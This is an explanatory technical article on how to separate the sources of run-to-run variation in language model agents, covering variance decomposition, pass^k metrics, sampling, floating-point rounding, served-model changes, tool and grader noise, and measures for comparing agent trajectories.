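# Separating the Sources of Uncertainty in Repeated Runs of Language Model Agents

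## What does separating the sources of uncertainty mean?

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, so it can take many steps to complete a task. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, keeps the history of the task, gives the model access to tools, carries out the actions specified in its output and feeds back the results. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent as a system made of a model and a scaffold.

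An agent given the same task twice can take different steps and succeed only once. Anyone who wants to fix this inconsistency or plan around it has to know what caused it. The request may have been vague, a tool may have timed out, or the model may have randomly sampled an unlucky word early on. Each of these is a source of uncertainty, which is a factor that makes the course or result of an attempt uncertain because it varies or is unknown. Separating the sources means working out how much each one contributes to the uncertainty.

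### One booking, two runs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read and change a database. In one airline task, the customer asks to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and propose cancelling the booking and making a new one.

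In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts this task twice. The first time, it looks up the reservation, finds the fare class, explains the rule, gets the customer's consent, cancels and rebooks. The second time, it looks up the reservation and immediately calls the tool that changes flights. (The τ-bench tools enforce some rules and leave others to the written policy; in this example, nothing blocks the call.) Both attempts end with a friendly message that the new flight is booked.

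A run is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the ordered record of that run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write a trajectory as (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state, followed by actions a alternating with observations o, which are whatever a tool or a user returned. The outcome is separate from the trajectory. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent's last message reports a booking, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. In τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task calls for. The first run scores 1 and the second scores 0.

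The customer's hidden instructions were the same in both runs, and the database responds to a given action in a fixed way. According to Yao and colleagues, that leaves only the random sampling of two language models, the agent's and the simulated customer's. Perhaps the customer mentioned the fare class in the first run and not in the second, or perhaps the agent skipped a check that it usually makes. Two trajectories are not enough to tell which model's sampling made the difference. Separating the two sources requires holding one fixed while the other varies, for instance by giving the agent the same opening message fifty times and then fifty different wordings of it.

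### Variation, doubt and reliability

Discussions of agent uncertainty tend to run three things together, and the booking task is a good place to pull them apart.

Variation is a property of a set of runs, and it can be measured without knowing which runs were right. An agent that breaks the fare rule in all ten runs shows no variation in its results. Trajectories can also vary a lot across ten runs that all reach the correct booking, if the agent takes a different route each time.

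Uncertainty about whether a result is right concerns a single run, from the standpoint of someone who has not yet checked the database. Variation across runs does not measure this, because an agent can fail consistently. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) requires a good uncertainty score to be lower on average for successful trajectories than for failed ones. Whether a given score meets this requirement has to be tested.

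Reliability in use is broader than either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes four dimensions of it, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency (the same behaviour under the same conditions), robustness (tolerance of faults and rewordings), predictability (confidence that matches performance) and safety (limits on the damage when something fails). Safety matters a great deal to the airline customer. A failed run that leaves the old ticket alone and one that cancels it without a replacement both score 0, but the second leaves the customer without a ticket.

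### The law of total variance

The basic tool for dividing up variation is an identity from probability theory. Let Y be the result of a run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let S be a possible source of variation, such as the task. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S]).

The total variance equals the average variance that remains once S is fixed, plus the variance of the averages as S changes. If S is the task, the first term is within-task variance, the spread of results when the same agent repeats the same task. The second is between-task variance, the spread of the agent's average result from one task to another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses these names. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the same two terms prediction variance and data variance.

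An example with two imaginary agents shows why the split is useful. Agent A succeeds on three tasks with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0. Agent B succeeds on each with probability 0.5. The outcome of a run that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. A's within-task variance is therefore (0 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.083. Its task averages are 0.5, 0 and 0.5 away from the overall mean of 0.5, so its between-task variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.167.

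| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on the three tasks | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average success | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Between-task variance | 0.167 | 0 |
| Within-task variance | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| pass^2 | 0.417 | 0.25 |
| pass@2 | 0.583 | 0.75 |

The totals are equal because, for results that are either 0 or 1, the total variance is m(1−m), where m is the average success rate. Only the split of that variance between its sources adds information beyond the accuracy.

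The last two rows show what the split means in practice. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed; both are averaged over tasks. For A, pass^2 is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.417 and pass@2 is (1 + 0.75 + 0)/3 = 0.583. For B, they are 0.25 and 0.75. B is better for a programmer who can test two attempts and keep the one that works, while A is better for an airline whose customers each need the right answer the first time. pass^2 is exactly m² plus the between-task variance from the law (0.25 + 0.167 for A), and pass^2 and pass@2 always add up to 2m. At a fixed accuracy, higher between-task variance therefore raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount.

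Evaluators don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate pass^k and pass@k from repeated runs. If a task has c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For pass@k it is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). With two successes in four runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 1/6. Squaring the observed success rate would give 1/4, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because random variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square.

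The same reasoning can reveal between-task variance in published figures. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at their retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row, was only about 25%. The drop shows inconsistency, as they concluded. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, however, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The gap between 2% and 25% comes from between-task variance: the model almost always succeeded on many of the tasks and failed mostly on the others.

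The identity is arithmetic, so it always holds, but reading its terms as causes takes more care. The within-S term includes all the variation that S leaves out. If S is the task, that term combines the effects of the agent's sampling, the customer's wording and the slow server. Wiedmann and colleagues instead chose the agent's configuration as S, including what information it received, how much time it had and which model it used. They found that about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating an identical configuration. Identifying what produced that variance would take another experiment that controls a further factor.

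The shares also depend on both the agent and the tasks. Without the first and third tasks in the example, A would be indistinguishable from B, even though A itself had not changed. Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low between-task share can mean that the agent is erratic or that the tasks are too similar in difficulty.

Some variation comes from sources acting together. Wiedmann and colleagues found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. The variance from such a combination is an interaction, and assigning it wholly to time or wholly to information would be arbitrary.

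### Ignorance, ambiguity and forecasts

An older distinction divides uncertainty by whether more knowledge could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the model knew more. If a customer writes "move me to Friday" when two Fridays are possible, no amount of training will reveal which one the customer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know but could in principle learn, such as the rule on basic economy tickets. Lin and colleagues point out that ambiguity is a reason to ask the customer, while missing knowledge is a reason to look something up or hand the case to someone else.

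There is a formula for this too, built much like the law of total variance but with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, in place of variance:

H(E_θ[p(y|x,θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y|x,θ))] + I(y;θ|x).

Here x is the input, y is the answer, and θ is the model's parameters, which are treated as uncertain. The first term on the right is the average spread of answers within each candidate model (aleatoric uncertainty), and the second measures how much the candidate models disagree (epistemic uncertainty). But a deployed language model has one fixed set of parameters. With only one candidate there is no disagreement, so the second term is zero. Lin and colleagues warn that uncertainty from lack of knowledge is then counted as aleatoric.

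Variance between runs of the same task can therefore be aleatoric or epistemic, so it is a mistake to equate that division with the split between runs and tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), for example, applies classical variance components to scores on a code benchmark and labels the result an aleatoric/epistemic split. But A's 50% success rate on its middle task could arise in either of two ways. If the customer's request is ambiguous and A guesses, the within-task variance is aleatoric. If A has only a shaky grasp of the fare rule, the variance is epistemic, because a better-informed model would succeed every time. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the two-way division too crude for language models and prefer to locate uncertainty in the input, the parameters, the probabilities of the next word or word fragment, and the procedure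 that picks from those probabilities.

Forecasts of success are calibrated when their stated confidence matches the observed success rate, so 80% of the runs given 80% confidence should succeed. A forecaster who says 50% before every run is perfectly calibrated for both A and B, but those forecasts don't help distinguish the runs that will succeed from the ones that will fail.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that missing ability. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure as more uncertain than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the forecaster knows each agent's true success rate on each task, the forecasts for A are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the AUROC is 17/18, or about 0.94. For B, every forecast is 0.5, and the AUROC is also 0.5. So how well anyone can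 predict failure from the task alone depends on how much of the variance lies between tasks. Doing better with B would require information from inside the run, and usable information of that kind has been hard to find. Oh and colleagues tested scores based on word probabilities and on the model's own stated confidence, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on a successor of τ-bench, and got AUROCs between about 0.47 and 0.69.

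### Three senses of "decomposition"

The literature on agents uses "decomposition" for three operations. The first is splitting a variance among causes, or at least among factors that someone has varied or recorded, as Wang and Mustahsan and colleagues do. The second is finding recurring patterns in data. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Every Response Counts* with tensor decomposition, which looks for patterns shared across repeated runs. They present it as a way to disentangle distinct sources of uncertainty. The third is listing separate aspects of a broad idea, as Rabanser and colleagues do when they decompose reliability into four dimensions.

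A method can do any one of these without the others. Splitting variance between and within tasks requires only a grid of ones and zeros, without trajectories, so it cannot reveal a pattern in what the agent did. A search for patterns will find them in fifty repeats of one booking with every setting fixed, but it cannot attribute a share of the differences to any factor, because none was deliberately varied across those repeats.

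Lists of aspects come closest to overlapping with the variance split. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as (2p−1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. This equals 1 minus four times the within-task variance, so with the true success rates A would score 0.667 and B would score 0. The measure ranks the two agents sensibly by how steady they are, but it doesn't show whether B's inconsistency comes from the customer's wording, the model's sampling or the tools.

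## Why do identical runs of an agent differ?

Within-task variance measures how much the results of identical runs differ, but it doesn't separate the causes. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks the model's words at random. The rest comes from rounding errors in the hardware, from providers that change the models they serve, and from tools, simulated users and graders that don't respond the same way every time.

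### Random sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula for turning the logits z into probabilities:

P(i,T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T is the temperature, which the developer sets. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 87%, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 51%. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

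In this example, two runs at T = 1 pick the same token about 51% of the time. Most positions in a text are far more predictable, but an agent's run can contain thousands of tokens. If two runs picked the same token with 99% probability at each position, they would have a 37% chance of being identical after 100 tokens and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 1,000.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) stresses that this randomness is a design choice with benefits. For instance, an application can sample several solutions to a maths problem and keep the most common answer. Developers who don't want the randomness can use greedy decoding, which in theory makes every run identical, though in practice runs can still differ.

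### Rounding and batch size

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and the result rounds back down. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

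The order of additions can change between two identical requests because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on traffic, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Joshi and colleagues explain that each kernel can be deterministic for a given batch while a user, who can't see the other requests, gets varying results.

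In September 2025, Horace He published an analysis of this problem in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes its central claim that nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic primarily because the load on the server, and thus the batch size, varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary with the same title as the article, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 distinct completions. With kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

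Yuan and colleagues measured how much the number format matters. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on twelve hardware set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, over 90% of the answers to MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, diverged between set-ups in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Only the format changed between these two conditions, so the drop is good evidence that rounding caused the divergence.

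The set-up affected scores much less than it affected the text. In BF16, the same model's accuracy on MATH500 had a standard deviation of about 1 point across the set-ups, so most of the diverging answers must have ended up equally right or wrong. The standard deviation was 9 points on AIME'24, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

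Evidence is mixed on whether larger batches make token probabilities more variable. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more with larger ones. But Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs at each batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and mixed the test question with other requests. Neither result gives a general rule for choosing a batch size.

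### Changes in the served model

Providers can also change the model served under a given name, or the hardware and software that run it. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x", requested one token and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values always fluctuate a little, so they counted a change only when the averages over adjacent 24-hour windows differed by far more than the endpoint's usual fluctuation.

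Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their parameters. The method can't distinguish an updated model from new infrastructure, and no provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

The rate is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, or a chance of less than 2% in a given week. A change of this size is therefore unlikely to explain differences between ten runs made in one afternoon, but it could well explain differences between this month's runs and runs from last spring.

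### Tools, simulated users and graders

Tools also add variation when they depend on things outside the evaluator's control. For example, a search engine can reorder its results, a web page can change or a server can time out. *EnvPilot* (2026) tested an agent that sets up software environments, running it three times at temperature 0 on 112 tasks. The agent succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 tasks (75.0%, 69.6% and 77.7%). The paper lists small fluctuations in the model's output, network delays and varying responses from online services as possible reasons, but the three totals aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

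A simulated user, like the customer in τ-bench, is a second language model, so its sampling and rounding can also make runs differ. An evaluator who sees only the agent's side could mistake a change in what the customer mentions for inconsistency in the agent.

Graders can vary too. A program like the database check in τ-bench gives the same result every time it grades a given run, but a language model judging the trajectory may not. This variation is easier to isolate than the others because grading happens after the run and doesn't change the trajectory, so the evaluator can save one run and grade it twenty times.

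*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the overall problem to "flaky" software tests, which pass and then fail although nobody has changed the program. After one failed run, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause was a real defect, an unlucky sample, a temporary condition in the environment or some combination.

### How one token changes a whole run

Most rounding errors don't change the text, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues report a case in BF16. On one hardware set-up, the most likely next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. On another, with the same question and the same preceding text, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore continued one answer with "know" and the other with "have".

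The gap between the two logits in the first case was ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the logits lay in that range, rounding one of them to the next number was enough to open or close the gap.

Fu and colleagues explain that near-ties are vulnerable because the same change in logits shifts the probabilities more there. When they repeated each request 50 times, the logits fluctuated by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities fluctuated mainly when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between their logits. Raising d by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but it moves 99% only to 99.1%. About 90% of the token probabilities they recorded varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 repeats,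 and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. In a long run, even that small fraction leaves many tokens that could flip.

After a flip, the chosen token becomes part of the text the model reads, so it changes the probabilities of all later tokens. In an agent, those tokens eventually form a tool call. A different call returns a different result, which also becomes part of the text.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this process in two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to make the Paginator class in the web framework Django work with Python's standard iteration. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke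 the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

One pair of runs can't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, because further flips may have followed. To test this, one would restart the agent from that point many times with each wording and compare the success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method for such experiments that reconstructs the exact state before a step, changes the step and runs the agent from there.

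### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

The Django case comes from a much larger experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automated tests check whether the agent's fix works. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding agents), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, nano-agent (a minimal one the researchers wrote) and R2E-Gym (a fuller one). Each combination ran at both its recommended temperature and temperature 0. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations over the 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories.

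The best and worst of the ten scores for each configuration were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. A gain of 2 or 3 points between a single run before a change to the agent and a single run after it may therefore be noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36.

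Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread, as three of the comparisons show:

| Agent | Mean score ± standard deviation at the recommended temperature | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |

The standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points across the six configurations at temperature 0. The paper's abstract reports standard deviations above 1.5 "even at temperature 0", which is true of only some of these configurations.

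These figures also understate how erratic the agents were on individual tasks, because variations on different tasks cancel out in the average. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a score over 500 tasks is the square root of (within-task variance / 500). A standard deviation of 1.5 points then corresponds to a within-task variance of about 0.11, out of a possible 0.25. *SWE-agent* (2024) found the same effect earlier. Over six runs on a smaller version of the benchmark, its agent averaged 17.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, yet it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

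Results also varied between repeated attempts in the newer study. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The experiment's largest gain from single attempts to pass@5, 24.9 points, came from a configuration at temperature 0.

Earlier evidence had suggested that greedy decoding was nearly enough to make runs repeatable. *SWT-Bench* (2024) found much less variation between repeats at temperature 0 than at higher temperatures. However, that comparison used GPT-4 with a single prompt rather than an agent working through many steps. Longer outputs contain more near-ties between candidate tokens, and an agent's tool calls give an early difference more ways to grow, which may explain the contrast.

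The runs in the 2026 experiment also diverged early, typically within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. A constant 1.2% chance of diverging at each token would also give a median of 56, and two runs would almost never stay identical for 1,000 tokens. Early divergence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the start of a run is especially unstable.

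A different token also does not always matter. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that the useful question is which differences affect later steps. They treat two results as equivalent if they agree on every property that the next step uses, such as whether a patch passes its tests and which files it modifies. By that standard, two runs that reach the same working patch through different reasoning have not diverged.

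### Removing the tools' variation

Bjarnason and colleagues let the agent's environment vary along with everything else. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) removed this source of variation by writing ten simulated tools, including a calendar, an email account and a contact list, that always return the same output for the same input. Six models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs in total. Fixed rules scored the results, so the grading couldn't vary either.

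Runs of the same task still differed. The sequences of tools in two runs had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the arguments passed to those tools, such as dates and search terms, averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word. Because the tools, the user's request and the grader were all fixed, these differences must have come from the models and the services that hosted them.

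Yagubyan ran everything at temperature 1, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of sampling, rounding and possible changes by the provider within that remainder. It also included no matching runs with live tools, so the results can't show how much variation real tools would have added.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and he recommends monitoring those steps to catch most of the variation. But even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so there were few later steps where runs could first differ.

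### Holding causes fixed

The general method for separating causes is to hold one fixed, repeat the runs and see how much variation remains. Each cause needs its own technique:

| Cause | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Reuse the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws |
| Rounding | Use kernels that add in the same order for every batch size |
| Served model | Run downloaded parameters on unchanging hardware and software |
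| Tools | Use simulated tools or recorded responses |
| Simulated user | Script the user's messages |
| Grader | Use a program with fixed rules |

Recorded responses work only while the agent makes calls that are in the recording. Once it makes a different call, the evaluator needs a simulation or the real tool.

Hosted models are harder to control. *Causal Agent Replay* points out that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting, so it reports how often a replayed step produces the same action instead of assuming that it will. A model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, did replay exactly. *AgentReplay* (2026) avoids the problem by feeding recorded tokens back into the system in place of newly generated ones. It does this to compare the speed of serving systems, but the method would also let an evaluator study tools or graders while the model's output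 stays constant.

A comparison meant to isolate one source of variation can fail if another source is left free to vary. Yuan and colleagues also tested the effect of rounding with sampling switched on, by comparing average accuracy across six hardware set-ups. For one model on the 30 AIME problems, with 64 runs per problem, the standard deviation of this average across set-ups was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, the reverse of what they expected. They attributed this to the small number of problems. Sampling alone could easily produce such figures. If the within-task variance were 0.1, the average over 30 × 64 answers would have a standard deviation of 0.72 points even if rounding had no effect.

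### Why the contributions need not add up

Switching off one source of variation and measuring the drop in the total does not reliably give that source's share, because the total can rise instead. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B in nano-agent had a standard deviation of 0.7 points at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.2 points at temperature 0. With sampling switched off, the variance rose from 0.49 to 1.44. Subtraction would give sampling a share of −0.95, which makes no sense as a part of a total.

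Some of this may be due to chance. Fu and colleagues give the approximate standard error of a standard deviation σ estimated from N runs as σ/√(2(N−1)). With ten runs, the two estimates are 0.7 ± 0.16 and 1.2 ± 0.28, so the gap between them is about one and a half times its standard error. This alone is weak evidence that temperature 0 made the agent less steady. A more telling result is that Bjarnason and colleagues report no decrease in spread at temperature 0 in any of their comparisons.

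A real increase in variance would also be possible. By the law of total variance, fixing a source of randomness does not raise the variance on average over the values that source normally takes. This applies to fixing the random seed, but not to greedy decoding, which chooses tokens differently and can change what the agent is able to do. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with greedy decoding. If an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time with sampling and 50% of the time with greedy decoding, its variance on that task rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Joshi and colleagues raise a related objection to judging models by greedy decoding, which is that a single greedy answer doesn't show the range of behaviour that users of a sampling model will see.

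Contributions can also fail to add up when either of two causes can produce the same variation alone. Suppose that a task's result depends on one near-tie, and that sampling or rounding, alone or together, settles it each way half the time. The variance is 0.25 with either or both causes active and zero with neither. If both are active, switching off either one leaves the variance unchanged, so each seems to contribute nothing. If neither is active, switching on either one raises the variance by 0.25, so each seems to contribute 0.25, and the sum is twice the actual total.

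To detect such overlaps, an evaluator has to test the causes in combination. For sampling and rounding, this requires four sets of runs on simulated tools, pairing either new seeds or a fixed seed with either ordinary kernels or kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. By the formula above, estimating each spread to within about 10% takes around 50 runs per set, five times as many as Bjarnason and colleagues did for each configuration.

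## How can whole runs be compared?

Experiments that hold one cause fixed need a way to measure how much the runs still differ. Comparing only the results misses many differences, since two runs can take different steps and both succeed. Comparing the exact text, as Bjarnason and colleagues did when they looked for the first differing token, is too strict, because one reworded sentence makes two runs count as different. Most methods reduce each trajectory to a simpler record, such as a list of the tools the agent used, and compare the records.

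Every such reduction throws something away. Three short runs of an invented task, in which an agent looks up a customer and answers a question about her, make the losses easy to see:

- Run A: search, read, search, answer
- Run B: search, search, read, answer
- Run C: the same actions as run A, but searching for the wrong person

### Counts and order of actions

The simplest record is the proportion of each type of action. For a run τ with T actions a₁, …, a_T, the proportion of type a is

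h_τ(a) = (1/T) Σ_t 1[a_t = a],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of proportions p and q through their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p,q) = ½ Σ_a p(a) log₂(p(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σ_a q(a) log₂(q(a)/m(a)).

The divergence is 0 when two runs have the same proportions of each type of action and 1 when they share no type of action. Runs A and B are each half searches, a quarter reads and a quarter answers, so their divergence is 0. A run that went through A's four actions twice would also have a divergence of 0 from A, because proportions don't depend on length.

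Published scores of this kind are not always directly comparable. Rabanser and colleagues average the divergence, while *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, uses its square root. If an agent skips A's second search, the divergence from A is 0.02 but the square root is 0.14.

Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. To find it, let D(i,j) be the cost of turning the first i actions of one run into the first j actions of the other. Then D(i,0) = i, D(0,j) = j, and

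D(i,j) = min{D(i−1,j) + 1, D(i,j−1) + 1, D(i−1,j−1) + 1[a_i ≠ b_j]}.

The final entry is the edit distance d_lev, and dividing by the length of the longer run puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

d̂(τ,τ′) = d_lev(τ,τ′) / max(T,T′).

Turning A into B takes two substitutions, in the second and third places, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5. Replacing those two actions with unrelated ones would also give 0.5, so the distance alone isn't enough to tell a swap from a change of plan.

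Rabanser and colleagues average each measure over all pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1. For A, B and C, the consistency of the action counts is 1. The three edit distances are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the consistency of the order is 0.67.

A cruder alternative is to count the distinct sequences of actions, which gives two here. In Yagubyan's experiment with simulated tools, the models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences in ten runs of a task. The count is easy to understand, but it is the same whether an agent takes the second sequence once in ten runs or five times, and whether the sequences differ in one step or in every step. It also tends to rise with the length of the runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.51 between the average number of steps on a task and the number of distinct sequences, and also relates such counts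 to failure.

### What the actions contain

Run C has a distance of 0 from run A on both measures, and it doesn't increase the number of distinct sequences. The agent looked up the wrong customer in run C, but the record doesn't show this because it contains only the names of the tools the agent used.

Raj and colleagues found a milder case. Their agent called the same function with the same main arguments in two runs, but in one run it also filled in an optional setting. The two calls looked identical in their record.

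Yagubyan therefore measures the overlap of the arguments separately. At each step, he divides the number of argument values that two calls share by the number of distinct values across the two calls. If run A searches for "Ana Silva" in "Lisbon" and run C searches for "Ana Souza" in "Lisbon", they share one value out of three, and the overlap of 0.33 reveals the error. But a search for "ana silva" in "Lisbon" also has an overlap of 0.33 with A's search, even if the database ignores capital letters. Some of the gap he found between tool order and arguments may come from such differences, which don't matter.

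In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to compare meanings instead, using a classifier that predicts whether one statement follows from another. Two actions are at distance 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. The authors count equivalent arguments as agreement and arguments that lead to different outcomes as contradiction. The capital letters should therefore give a distance of 0 and the wrong customer a distance of 1, if the classifier labels both cases correctly.

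Embeddings retain content without forcing it into three categories. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) convert every action and observation into a list of 3,072 numbers, so a run of T steps becomes a table with 2T rows. They simplify the table in two ways. The first averages all the rows, which loses the order, so runs A and B become identical if their steps contain the same texts. The second sorts similar steps into groups and records the sequence of groups. This keeps the order but loses the differences within a group, and C's search could easily fall in the same group as A's.

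Gill and colleagues measured how much information about the outcome these records retain by training simple classifiers on about 33 labelled runs of a task and testing them on its other runs. They used three benchmarks and three models, and included only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The best classifier for each combination of benchmark and model had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95.

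Taking order into account improved the classifiers surprisingly little. Classifiers that used pairs of consecutive groups beat those that ignored order by more than 0.01 AUROC in only one of the nine combinations (0.948 versus 0.913). For these tasks, the agent's actions and the observations it received mattered more than their order. The observations may also contain early signs of the outcome, such as error messages, so a classifier can predict the outcome well without identifying what went wrong.

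### How abstract each step is

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin record how abstract the agent's reasoning is at each point in a run and ignore its content. A plan for the whole task would be at one end of their scale and a detail of one line of code at the other.

They divide the reasoning into chunks and have a language model judge pairs of them. A statistical model called Plackett–Luce then turns the judgements into a score u for each chunk. For a pair, the chance that the judge ranks chunk i above chunk j is

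P(i above j) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j)).

So a chunk that wins three out of four comparisons with another scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin call the scores, listed in the order the chunks appear in the reasoning, a semantic abstraction trajectory.

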